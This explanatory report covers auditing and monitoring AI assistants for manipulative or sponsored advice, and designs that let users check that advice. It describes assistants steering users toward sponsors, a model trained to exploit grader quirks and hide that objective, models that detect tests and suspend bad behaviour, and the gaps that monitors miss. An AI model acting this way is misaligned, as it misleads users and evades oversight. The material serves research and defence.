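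Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150, significantly more than each of the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 is similarly capable and scored lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

The scores are hard to interpret. The researchers instructed the judge to count even one extra empathetic sentence or a seemingly neutral suggestion as manipulation if the model had planned it, and not to give zeros lightly. The judge could also read the model's planning notes, where the researchers had asked the model to explain how it would reach its hidden goal. Almost any model that followed its instructions would therefore get a roughly moderate score under this procedure.

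Yue and colleagues also had annotators score 1,680 of the conversations. After adjusting for how strict each annotator was, they found a correlation of 0.459 between the human scores and the judge's. They consider this strong evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems generous, since it means the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The human scores may be unreliable too, since some annotators gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120.

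The test shows even less about how real people would respond. The researchers told the simulated user that it had a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses, so they partly built the effect of manipulation into the test. The judge's ratings of how well the user resisted fell sharply as its manipulation scores rose (correlation −0.89), but one model gave both ratings after reading the same conversation. The correlation is also between averages over hundreds of conversations, which tend to correlate more strongly than scores for individual conversations. The simulations can't show welfare loss in shopping decisions either, because the instructions for generating those scenarios ruled out any clearly better option.

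Comparing one model under different instructions is more informative, because if the judge is consistently harsh or lenient, the effect cancels out. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points when the researchers told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, and rose by 0.70 when they told it to pursue a particular outcome. GPT-5.4's simulated users resisted about equally well under both instructions. The judge's scores can still be misleading. Telling DeepSeek to be objective raised its score for hiding a preference behind neutral language, which Yue and colleagues suggest may only reflect more cautious wording. An auditor who relied on the total score could therefore penalise an assistant for being neutral.

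The tested model may also behave differently with simulated users than with real people. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative wording more often in artificial dialogues. Simulations are therefore best for finding conversations worth a closer look, which researchers can then repeat with human participants.

### Looking for hidden objectives inside a model

All of these tests are based on what an assistant says. Researchers with access to the model itself can also look for the cause of a bias. They may search the training data or use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components. Many of these correspond to a recognisable idea, such as flattery or a particular company. If a component related to commissions were active whenever the assistant compared funds, researchers would have good reason to investigate, even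 if each answer looked reasonable.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested such methods on a model with a known fault. Researchers at Anthropic trained the model on documents about supposed quirks of the system that scores answers in training, and taught it to exploit them. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

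This is encouraging, but the task was in one respect easier than a real audit. The training documents described the quirks explicitly, so a team could find the explanation by searching for the right words. A company whose assistant had learned from thousands of user ratings to favour a fund would have no such document.

A larger and more recent test, *AuditBench* (2026), had more mixed results. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviours with different sets of tools. It generally did best with tools that only generated varied questions for the model, while tools for looking inside the model helped less. The investigator's skill may partly explain this, since some tools that worked well by themselves did not improve its results.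 Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were also easier to investigate than those that had learned it from examples.

In both studies, researchers deliberately gave each model a distinct behaviour, so the results don't show how well these methods would find a slight bias that developed by accident. A model with such a bias may not contain anything that resembles an objective. Its training data may simply have included more praise of one fund than of another. If the bias comes from a sponsor in the system prompt, the auditor can find the cause just by reading the prompt.

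### How an audit can mislead

**The bias may affect only a few users.** In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to manipulate the small share of simulated users who were susceptible. Suppose an assistant steers 2% of its users on half of their questions and doesn't steer anyone else. The average bias is one percentage point, which would take about 8,600 pairs to detect in a representative sample. But a hundred pairs written from the point of view of a susceptible user would show about fifty changed answers. The auditor doesn't know in advance who is susceptible, so the test questions should come from many kinds of people, and the report should give results for each group as well as the average.

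An auditor who checks only what an answer contains can miss bias in what it leaves out. An assistant may recommend the right fund whether or not the operator earns money from it, but mention the fund's fee only when the operator earns nothing. To detect this, the auditor should list what a good answer must include before running the test, then count the missing items in each case.

Most audits start from an empty conversation, but a real user may have told her assistant about her savings, her divorce and her fear of a market crash. OpenAI points out that its Model Spec describes only the model, while the product also includes features such as memory and custom instructions. An auditor who tests the model alone could miss a bias that depends on these features. Audits would be more realistic if they used accounts with months of invented history or conversations donated by real users.

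**The model may detect the test.** The European Commission's examples of deception include a system that detects an evaluation and suspends its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. Such a system could fall under the ban if significant harm is likely. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that, given one test conversation and one real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this. A model that detects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but a good result becomes less convincing. Matched pairs offer some protection because each conversation contains only one ordinary question. Questions adapted from real users' messages are also harder to recognise as tests than exam problems about "Fund A" and "Fund B".

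**Manipulative wording is a poor measure of influence.** When Akbulut and colleagues told their model to use cues such as appeals to fear or guilt, they found such cues in 30.3% of its answers about public policy. When they gave it only a covert goal, they found them in 8.8%. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs and behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence. An auditor who ranks assistants by their wording could therefore rank the more influential one as safer.

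Audit results from one subject or country may not apply to another. The model in that study was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and its effects in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. An assistant that passes an audit of its answers to Americans' questions about savings could still give biased health advice in India.

### What outside auditors can see

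An outside researcher can usually pay for direct access to a company's model, write a system prompt and run thousands of matched pairs. This shows how the model responds when the system prompt names a sponsor, but not whether any actual operator's prompt names one. To find that out, the researcher has to test the finished product, where they can't see the system prompt or change who profits.

| Who audits | What they can usually do | What they usually lack |
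|---|---|---|
| A user or journalist | Ask the finished assistant matched questions and publish the answers | The system prompt, other users' conversations, enough time for thousands of pairs |
| An outside researcher | Run large tests on the model with invented sponsors; inspect the internals of models that anyone can download | The operator's real instructions and commissions, users' histories and outcomes, the training data |
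| The operator | Read its own instructions, change the sponsor, compare outcomes between groups of users | The internals and training data of a model it rents from another company |
| The developer | Inspect the model and its training data; do everything the operator can in its own products | Knowledge of the deals that other operators have made |
| An EU market surveillance authority | Investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and demand documents | Outcomes that the company never collected |

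The organisations with the best access to an assistant have the least reason to publish an embarrassing result about it. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the relevant authority, so an outside researcher who finds a suspicious pattern can at least ask a body with more power to investigate.

Outsiders can also test an assistant without seeing its system prompt. If a travel site says which company's model it uses, a researcher can ask the site's assistant and the model itself the same questions. If the site's assistant consistently favours certain airlines more than the model does, that suggests the site has added something, though it may only be a more up-to-date list of fares. When a company announces a new sponsor, the researcher can ask the same questions before and after the deal begins, and compare any change with changes in a similar assistant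 that has no such deal.

Models also change or disappear, which makes it difficult to check anyone else's audit. The original flight-booking study included four OpenAI models, but Maier and colleagues could access only two of them. One of these, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had since changed the model but kept its name.

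## Building an assistant whose advice users can check

Models change, so an audit can soon be out of date. Checkable advice is meant to make users less dependent on old test results by letting them check each answer themselves. This fails if finding a flaw takes as long as working out the answer, because the user may as well do without the assistant.

The check also has to be worth its cost. It pays if

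*c* < *q* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of the check, including her time, *q* is the chance that the advice is flawed, *d* is the chance that the check finds the flaw, and *L* is what the flaw would cost her. Suppose one recommendation in ten is flawed and a check finds nine in ten flaws. Checking the dishwasher recommendation, where a flaw would cost her $30, is then worth $2.70, or a few minutes of her time. Checking the fund recommendation, where a flaw would cost her $45,000, is worth about $4,000. But she doesn't know *q*, and after years of advice that seemed good she will probably guess too low. The best checks therefore take so little time and money that even a user who trusts the assistant will make them.

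### Explanations and deciding first

Many assistants already explain their recommendations, but an explanation doesn't necessarily let users check the advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

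A likely reason is that a model can argue for whatever it recommends. For example, it might recommend the more expensive of two funds by saying "This fund spreads your money over hundreds of companies," which is true of both. A user who checks that statement will find it correct and feel more confident in the wrong choice. She learns more from a fact that could have counted against the recommendation, such as a comparison of the two funds' fees.

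Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that such measures, known as *cognitive forcing*, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in experiments with single decisions. However, three such measures failed to reduce a biased AI's influence on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures were least effective for participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. Deciding first also made no clear difference to the doctors described earlier.

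Deciding first can help only someone whose own first answer is reasonably good. Most of the smaller investors in the index-fund experiment, for example, would have committed to the worse provider. If a user then tells a sycophantic assistant what she decided, it may agree. She would probably do better to decide first what matters to her, since she knows that better than the assistant does, and let it search for options that fit.

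### Asking for a comparison

Maier and colleagues tested what may be the simplest design, a sentence that users add to their question. In their version of the flight-booking test, they added a request of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two older OpenAI models.

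Across 1,000 matched trials with the open-weight models, the request turned 465 sponsored recommendations into unsponsored ones or no clear choice, and the reverse happened six times. The request worked least well on IBM's small Granite 4.0, which still recommended the sponsored flight in 8% of trials. The request also worked better than an instruction from the operator. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the user's request lowered it to zero.

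The table itself may have helped little, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. When the researchers gave the models roughly that rule without asking for a table, the rate fell to 2.4% for the open-weight models and 6.5% for the OpenAI ones. They didn't test a table without the rule. Asking the model to drop its role at the booking site and act as an independent adviser worked much less well, with a rate of 20.1% for the open-weight models. Giving the model a clear criterion seems to protect users better than asking it to be independent.

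Flights suit this method unusually well. The two options differed mainly in price, and both were already in the conversation, so the model had little chance to hide one. A real assistant usually finds the options itself, so it can leave out the best one and still present the rest in a neutral table. The user also has to know to ask for a comparison, unless the developer makes it the default.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. The ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials. The researchers argue that a person in that position can't shop around, so comparisons won't protect her, but they didn't test the table request in this case. A table of only payday lenders could make the least expensive one look like a sensible choice. She would need a comparison that includes not borrowing, or asking a creditor for more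 time.

### The same advice in checkable form

Suppose the fictional woman asks where to put $500 a month for thirty years, and her assistant recommends Fund B because it is well established, widely diversified and easy to manage online. All of this can be true, and none of it helps her discover Fund A, which holds the same shares and charges less. A checkable answer to the same question might read:

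> You could change these criteria before the search began: the fund holds shares from around the world, you can sell at any time without a penalty, and it has the lowest yearly charge among the funds that meet both conditions. I recommend Fund A, which charges 0.1% a year. I rejected Fund B, which holds the same shares but charges 0.6%; Fund C, which charges 0.08% but holds only American shares; and a savings account, which is safer but holds no shares. Each fund's factsheet gives its yearly charge under "ongoing charges", and your broker's website lists every available fund and can sort them by charge. On $10,000, Fund A costs $10 a year and Fund B $60. If the shares earn 6.1% a year before charges, investing $500 a month for thirty years gives you about $502,000 in Fund A and $457,000 in Fund B. If you may need the money within five years, the savings account is worth considering. If your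 employer adds money only to Fund B, that contribution could outweigh the higher charge. The company that runs this assistant earns a commission on Fund B and none on Fund A.

She can look up two charges and sort one list in a few minutes, but learning how to choose a fund might take her several evenings. Unlike the vague notice in the index-fund experiment, the last line also names the product that pays the commission.

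An operator that wanted to push Fund B would now have to misstate a charge, leave out Fund A or choose criteria that favour Fund B. She could catch a false charge by reading a factsheet and a missing fund by sorting the broker's list. Slanted criteria are harder to catch, because a criterion like "a company with at least fifty years of experience" sounds prudent but might exclude Fund A. An assistant can also claim that it fixed the criteria in advance even if it chose them to fit the answer. The product is safer if it shows her the criteria and waits for her approval before it searches.

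This format suits some questions better than others. For her sore knee, the assistant could list the treatments it considered, link to a guideline and name the symptoms for which she should see a doctor. She still couldn't tell whether exercises would work for her, but a physiotherapist could review the list quickly and notice a missing treatment. For the quarrel, the assistant could state which facts came only from her account, and how its advice would change if her sister remembered the conversation differently. The format is a sketch, and experiments support only parts of it.

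### Second opinions

Asking a second assistant takes a minute and requires no expertise. If two assistants each err on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both err on only 1%. If their errors have a common cause, the figure is higher. For an error rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the two assistants' errors,

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to questions with two possible answers, where *p* is 10%.

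| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | First assistant's errors that the second exposes | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | None | 10% |

Real models do share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 analysis of 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions, found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Mistakes in the answer key may explain a few of these cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from many companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the companies had announced no connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so better assistants may be worse at catching each other's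 mistakes.

The choice of the second model matters a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. On a set of hard science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. Two assistants that each err on 10% of questions would give the same wrong answer on about 0.4% of all questions at the lowest share and about 6% at the highest.

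These studies measured mistakes on exams. A second assistant should be more useful for catching sponsored advice, because if another company makes it, it will often have different sponsors. It helps less if both assistants recommend a fund because the same promotional articles were in their training data, or if both agree with whatever the user says. She should ask the second assistant her original question in neutral words, without revealing the first one's answer. If the two disagree, she still won't know which is right, but she will know to look more closely at the decision.

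### Debates and critics

A second assistant can also argue against the first. Irving and co-authors proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than the models decides between them. A debate could expose omissions, because the model arguing against Fund B would strengthen its case by mentioning the fee.

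In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across several formats. Participants judged which of two statements was true about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for roughly half to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

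Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. It also had only about ninety people, so its final accuracy isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but users who read a debate will still often choose wrongly.

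Combining several people's judgements worked better. When Carro and colleagues took votes from small groups and gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. An individual user has no such group, but a consumer organisation could use one to review an assistant's common recommendations.

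Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Google's small Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of three AI judges that were all copies of the same model, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than judges who alone held the wrong one (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. A product that runs one model several times and reports that its "experts" agree may therefore offer little protection.

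A single independent critique may also provide most of the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it, then asked a weaker model to judge whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone. The judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

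In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to rely on the critic's objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and these problems had answers that a computer could verify. Still, a user can apply the idea by asking another company's assistant whether Fund B is the best choice and, if not, which fact she should look up. The critics in this study could agree with the proposer, which matters because a critic that must object will find fault with good advice too.

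In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together, step by step, instead of debating before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average but slightly hurt two stronger ones. A user may resemble the weak judges on unfamiliar topics, but she would lose the benefit of the dispute if both advisers shared a bias and quickly agreed.

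### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

A user can also question a single assistant. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. A good procedure should usually accept true claims (completeness) and reject false ones (soundness). *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the verifier can manage this because the prover has to produce the whole argument, while the verifier only checks one step at a time.

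If each question has a 50% chance of exposing a flaw and the questions are independent, three questions expose it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). This is probably too optimistic for people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check perfectly, whereas a person may misjudge even a prescribed check. Someone who doesn't know that two funds can hold the same shares may miss the flaw for the same reason all three times. Similarly, AI checkers may reject good answers or accept bad ones near the limit of their competence.

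Developers can train a model to make these checks easier. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model learns to write solutions and a weaker one learns to judge them, and the first is rewarded for solutions that the second can reliably verify. Kirchner and co-authors found in 2024 that the game also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. By contrast, training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing in experiments by Wen and co-authors.

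This made their model less accurate. It solved 60% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, and they named the gap a *legibility tax*. If the same happened with advice, users would get answers that were easier to check but wrong more often. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves the problem, and a translator is trained to rewrite the solution faithfully in a form the weaker model can verify. The paper reports that this avoids the loss of accuracy.

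Debate can also serve as a training method. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) provides the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting weaknesses in how its trainers grade it. The paper compares debate with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. This is relevant to advice because a model can earn a high score by flattering a user without helping her. However, none of these training experiments measured whether people made better personal decisions. Unlike a maths solution, which contains everything needed to check it, a recommendation to rest a sore knee depends on facts about the knee.

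### Keeping a record of predictions

Every design so far checks advice before the user acts on it. An outcome record could give her some of the feedback she otherwise lacks afterwards. When the assistant gives advice, it would write down a specific prediction, its probability and the date to check it. For the knee, it might predict a 70% chance that she can climb stairs without pain in six weeks if she does the exercises. Six weeks later, it would ask her whether she can and whether she did the exercises.

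The assistant can then score its forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the predicted probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. The record should also show *calibration*, meaning that about 70% of the events the assistant gave a 70% chance should happen. Somebody would have to pool many users' records to detect a small bias.

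Accurate predictions don't guarantee good advice. An assistant could correctly predict that Fund B will charge 0.6% and follow the market closely, and still be wrong to recommend it. The record therefore has to include the best option the assistant rejected. This comparison is easy for funds because she can look up how Fund A did without having bought it. If the shares rise by 8% in the first year, Fund A returns about 7.9% and Fund B about 7.4%. If they fall by 10%, Fund A loses about 10.1% and Fund B about 10.5%. Luck affects both funds equally, so she can see a difference after a single year that she couldn't detect from Fund B's results alone.

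The same method works for advice about flights, insurance and appliances whose prices and ratings are public. It doesn't work for advice about the knee or the quarrel, because the record can show overconfidence but not whether different advice would have been better.

The case for outcome records rests on this reasoning and on experiments with feedback, not on trials of the records themselves. In those experiments, an adviser's good record also made people easier to mislead. An operator could exploit this by filling the record with easy predictions or by not following up on doubtful ones. To prevent that, the user or an independent organisation should keep the original entries. The score should include every prediction that came due, with a separate count of those that nobody checked.

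### Warnings and monitors

A monitor watches the conversation and warns the user when the assistant appears to manipulate her. The warning could do more than a "Sponsored" label, which had no clear effect in the book experiment, because it can point to a particular sentence when it matters.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such an interface, called DISARM, and tested it with 488 people. Each participant sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. For about half of the participants, DISARM interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then marked each manipulative reply with a small tag. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the incentive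 behind it. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale without the DISARM interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Participants with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30). DISARM affected their opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their intention to act on the advice. It didn't reduce participants' confidence in their beliefs, which rose by about 11 points in both groups.

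The result shows what a monitor could achieve if it knew the assistant's plan. DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which no real operator with a secret sponsor would share. Smith and colleagues had tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, but their AI classifier barely agreed with human annotators, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so the task itself may be hard.

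Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the study doesn't show whether the warnings would also turn people against good advice. It also tested all parts of DISARM together, so the opening notice may have caused most of the effect. In earlier interviews, 12 participants found the tags useful but rarely used a detailed panel beside the conversation, and the team then removed the panel.

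Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, in which a separate open-weight model read each of an assistant's replies without access to the assistant's plans. An animated dog barked when the model detected one of five patterns, including flattery and favouritism toward a brand. The researchers tested the system on 150 people who planned a trip to Paris and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. They had planted manipulation in ten of the chatbot's 28 replies.

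Participants without a monitor followed 71.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 53.7% for those who received warnings they could dismiss. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot promoted the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the participants without a monitor (about 15 people) chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable warnings (about 4 people). Each group had only 30 participants.

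Requiring a written reply to each warning seemed to add nothing. Participants in that group followed 63% of the steered suggestions, a rate not clearly different from that of either other group. Teaching people about the five patterns beforehand brought the rate to about 60%, also not a clear improvement. The researchers suspect that writing a reply competes for the attention people need to examine the advice, but they didn't measure attention.

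The warnings changed decisions without making people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the dismissable warnings didn't significantly increase flagging or later awareness. Conversely, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the promoted product.

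False alarms are a serious problem for everyday use. In the group with dismissable warnings, the monitor missed about one of the ten planted manipulations and raised about four alarms on the 18 neutral replies. Roughly a third of its warnings were wrong, even though the researchers had planted manipulation in many of the replies. If only one reply in twenty were manipulative and the monitor were equally accurate, about five warnings in six would be false, and most users would probably learn to ignore the warnings. The published results also cover only steered suggestions, so they don't show whether the false alarms led people to reject good suggestions.

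Neither monitor checked for the fictional woman's problem. A calm, accurate description of Fund B contains no flattery or false urgency, so a monitor that checks for manipulative language would probably not flag it. A monitor that looked up Fund B and searched for a cheaper fund with the same shares would catch the problem, however politely the assistant recommended Fund B. Ratings from independent models, like those that modestly improved physicians' scores, could also help if the models compared the recommendation with its alternatives.

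A monitor also gives advice, and it has access to every conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that it should run on the user's device and that outsiders should audit it, because a company that could see which users are easiest to steer might want to use that knowledge.

### Matching designs to causes

The designs address different causes of poor advice, so a developer would probably need to combine several.

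| Design | Causes it addresses best | What it tends to miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a stated criterion | Sponsorship; consistent favouritism toward one company | Options the assistant leaves out; harmful products; questions with no simple criterion | Large effect in simulated flight bookings |
| Sources, calculation and rejected options | Sponsorship; outdated facts; wrong arithmetic | Slanted criteria; facts the user can't judge | Indirect, from studies of when explanations help |
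| Deciding before seeing the advice | Sycophancy, if the user keeps her view to herself | Cases where her own first answer is poor | Mixed, with no clear benefit for doctors |
| Second assistant | Sponsorship by one operator; errors specific to one model | Errors from shared training data; flattery by both assistants | Strong evidence that models share errors; little on personal advice |
| Debate or independent critic | Omissions; one-sided arguments | Facts that neither model knows; critics no better than the judge | Improved human judgement in one experiment; mixed with AI judges |
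| Training for verifiable answers | Errors in reasoning; convincing but wrong answers | Advice whose quality depends on facts outside the answer | Mathematics and other problems with known solutions |
| Outcome record | Overconfidence; any consistent bias, if the rejected option's result is public | Slow or unobservable outcomes; selective follow-up | None from direct trials |
| Warnings from a monitor | Flattery, pressure and openly one-sided praise | Calm, accurate recommendations of a worse product | Two single-session experiments, one of which used the chatbot's own plans |

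## Deciding how far to rely on an assistant's advice

Most of these designs are still experimental, so for now users and organisations must decide how far to rely on assistants whose advice they can only partly check. Relying less is not always safer, because someone who ignores an assistant also loses its good advice.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers call reliance *appropriate* when a person can tell good advice from bad and acts on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting bad advice, and under-reliance means rejecting good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Almost all used lay participants, and few tracked how reliance changes over time.

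In most of these experiments, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. This makes it possible to calculate two rates, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas. In plain words, they are

relative AI reliance = times she switched to the right advice / times she was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer / times she was right and the advice was wrong

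Suppose a user's first answer was wrong and the assistant's advice was right 40 times, and she switched to the advice 30 times. Another 10 times, her answer was right and the advice was wrong, and she kept her answer 4 times. She took good advice 75% of the time but resisted bad advice only 40% of the time. Her overall switching rate (36 times out of 50) doesn't show this difference. Someone who always follows the assistant would score 100% and 0% on these two measures, and someone who never does would score the reverse.

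These rates rely on hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that a person has to decide before she knows whether the advice is right. If an assistant is right in 70% of disagreements and she can't tell which ones, she does best to follow it every time, even though the other 30% will count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore compare her with a perfectly rational person who has the same information. They distinguish between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

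The second loss can be much larger. Suppose a user and her assistant disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Fifty are about facts, where the assistant is right 90% of the time, and fifty are about her own life, where it is right 40% of the time. If she follows it on the facts and trusts herself on the rest, she gets 75 right. If she always follows it, she gets 65 right. If she follows it on a random half of the questions, she relies on it as often as she should but gets only 50 right. Becoming more sceptical of all its advice can therefore leave her worse off than always following it.

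General warnings achieve little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. An organisation could produce such a description by testing the assistant on its own past cases with known answers. A disclaimer may not protect the organisation legally either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

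### When a check is worth its cost

Under the rule from the previous section, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of a flaw × the chance of catching it × the loss avoided. The amount worth spending therefore rises with the stakes. Suppose the advice has a 5% chance of being flawed and a check catches the flaw half the time. For the fund choice, with $45,000 at stake, the check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.5 × $45,000 = $1,125. For a purchase with $10 at stake, it is worth up to 25 cents.

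The user can often apply the rule without knowing how likely the advice is to be bad. If the same check takes an hour that she values at $30, it is worth doing for the fund whenever the chance of bad advice is above 30 / (0.5 × 45,000), or 1 in 750. For the $10 purchase, even a $5 check can't save her money on average, however likely the advice is to be bad.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the check also wrongly flags 10% of good advice, and she responds by choosing the worse fund, those mistakes cost her 0.95 × 0.10 × $45,000 = $4,275 on average, almost four times what the check is worth. When advice fails the check, she should therefore look more closely before rejecting it.

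That suggests starting with a cheap check and paying for a better one only if doubt remains. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), which studies the verification of AI reasoning on problems such as Sudoku, shows that the best policy of this kind has two thresholds. The user accepts the answer if its probability of being right is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the probability is below the lower one, and uses the stronger check in between. Suppose an independent adviser charges $200 and is always right. If following bad advice or rejecting good advice would cost the user $500, she should pay him only when she thinks the assistant's advice has a 40% to 60% chance of being right. If either mistake would cost $45,000, she should pay him unless she is more than 99.5% sure that the advice is right or equally sure that it is wrong.

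People follow this logic only in part. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they based their checking on how serious the consequences of an error would be for them, and 11% said they didn't check at all. People may also have trouble telling which answers need checking. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones when they had no information about the model's uncertainty. When they saw a rating of the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, they reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.

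Leaving small decisions unchecked is reasonable, but a self-interested adviser can take advantage of it. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) models a platform that earns more from one product than from another, with customers who differ in how burdensome they find checking. Each customer checks only if the burden is smaller than the loss she expects from accepting blindly, so the bad products sell to those who don't check. If the platform commits to a policy in advance, making checks easier for everyone can even lead to more false recommendations, because some customers will now check whatever it does and it gains less by keeping its standards high for them. If it can't commit, easier checks never have this effect. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that users who don't check can't count on more careful users to keep an adviser honest.

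Someone therefore has to pool small decisions to look for bias in them, as the audits described earlier do. Suppose a company's staff book 20,000 trips a year through an assistant, and bias in its advice would cost $10 a trip. With the same 5% chance of bias and a 50% chance of finding it, a traveller should spend no more than 25 cents on a check. But one audit could find a bias that affects all the trips, which together put $200,000 at stake, so the audit is worth up to $5,000 a year.

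### What blanket distrust costs

The index-fund results of Greubel and colleagues (23.6 percentage points more good choices after honest advice, 29.3 fewer after steered advice) give a rough idea of what refusing all advice would cost. If a share *s* of advisers steer and a user can't tell which, taking advice changes her chance of choosing well by

(1 − *s*) × 23.6 − *s* × 29.3 = 23.6 − 52.9*s*

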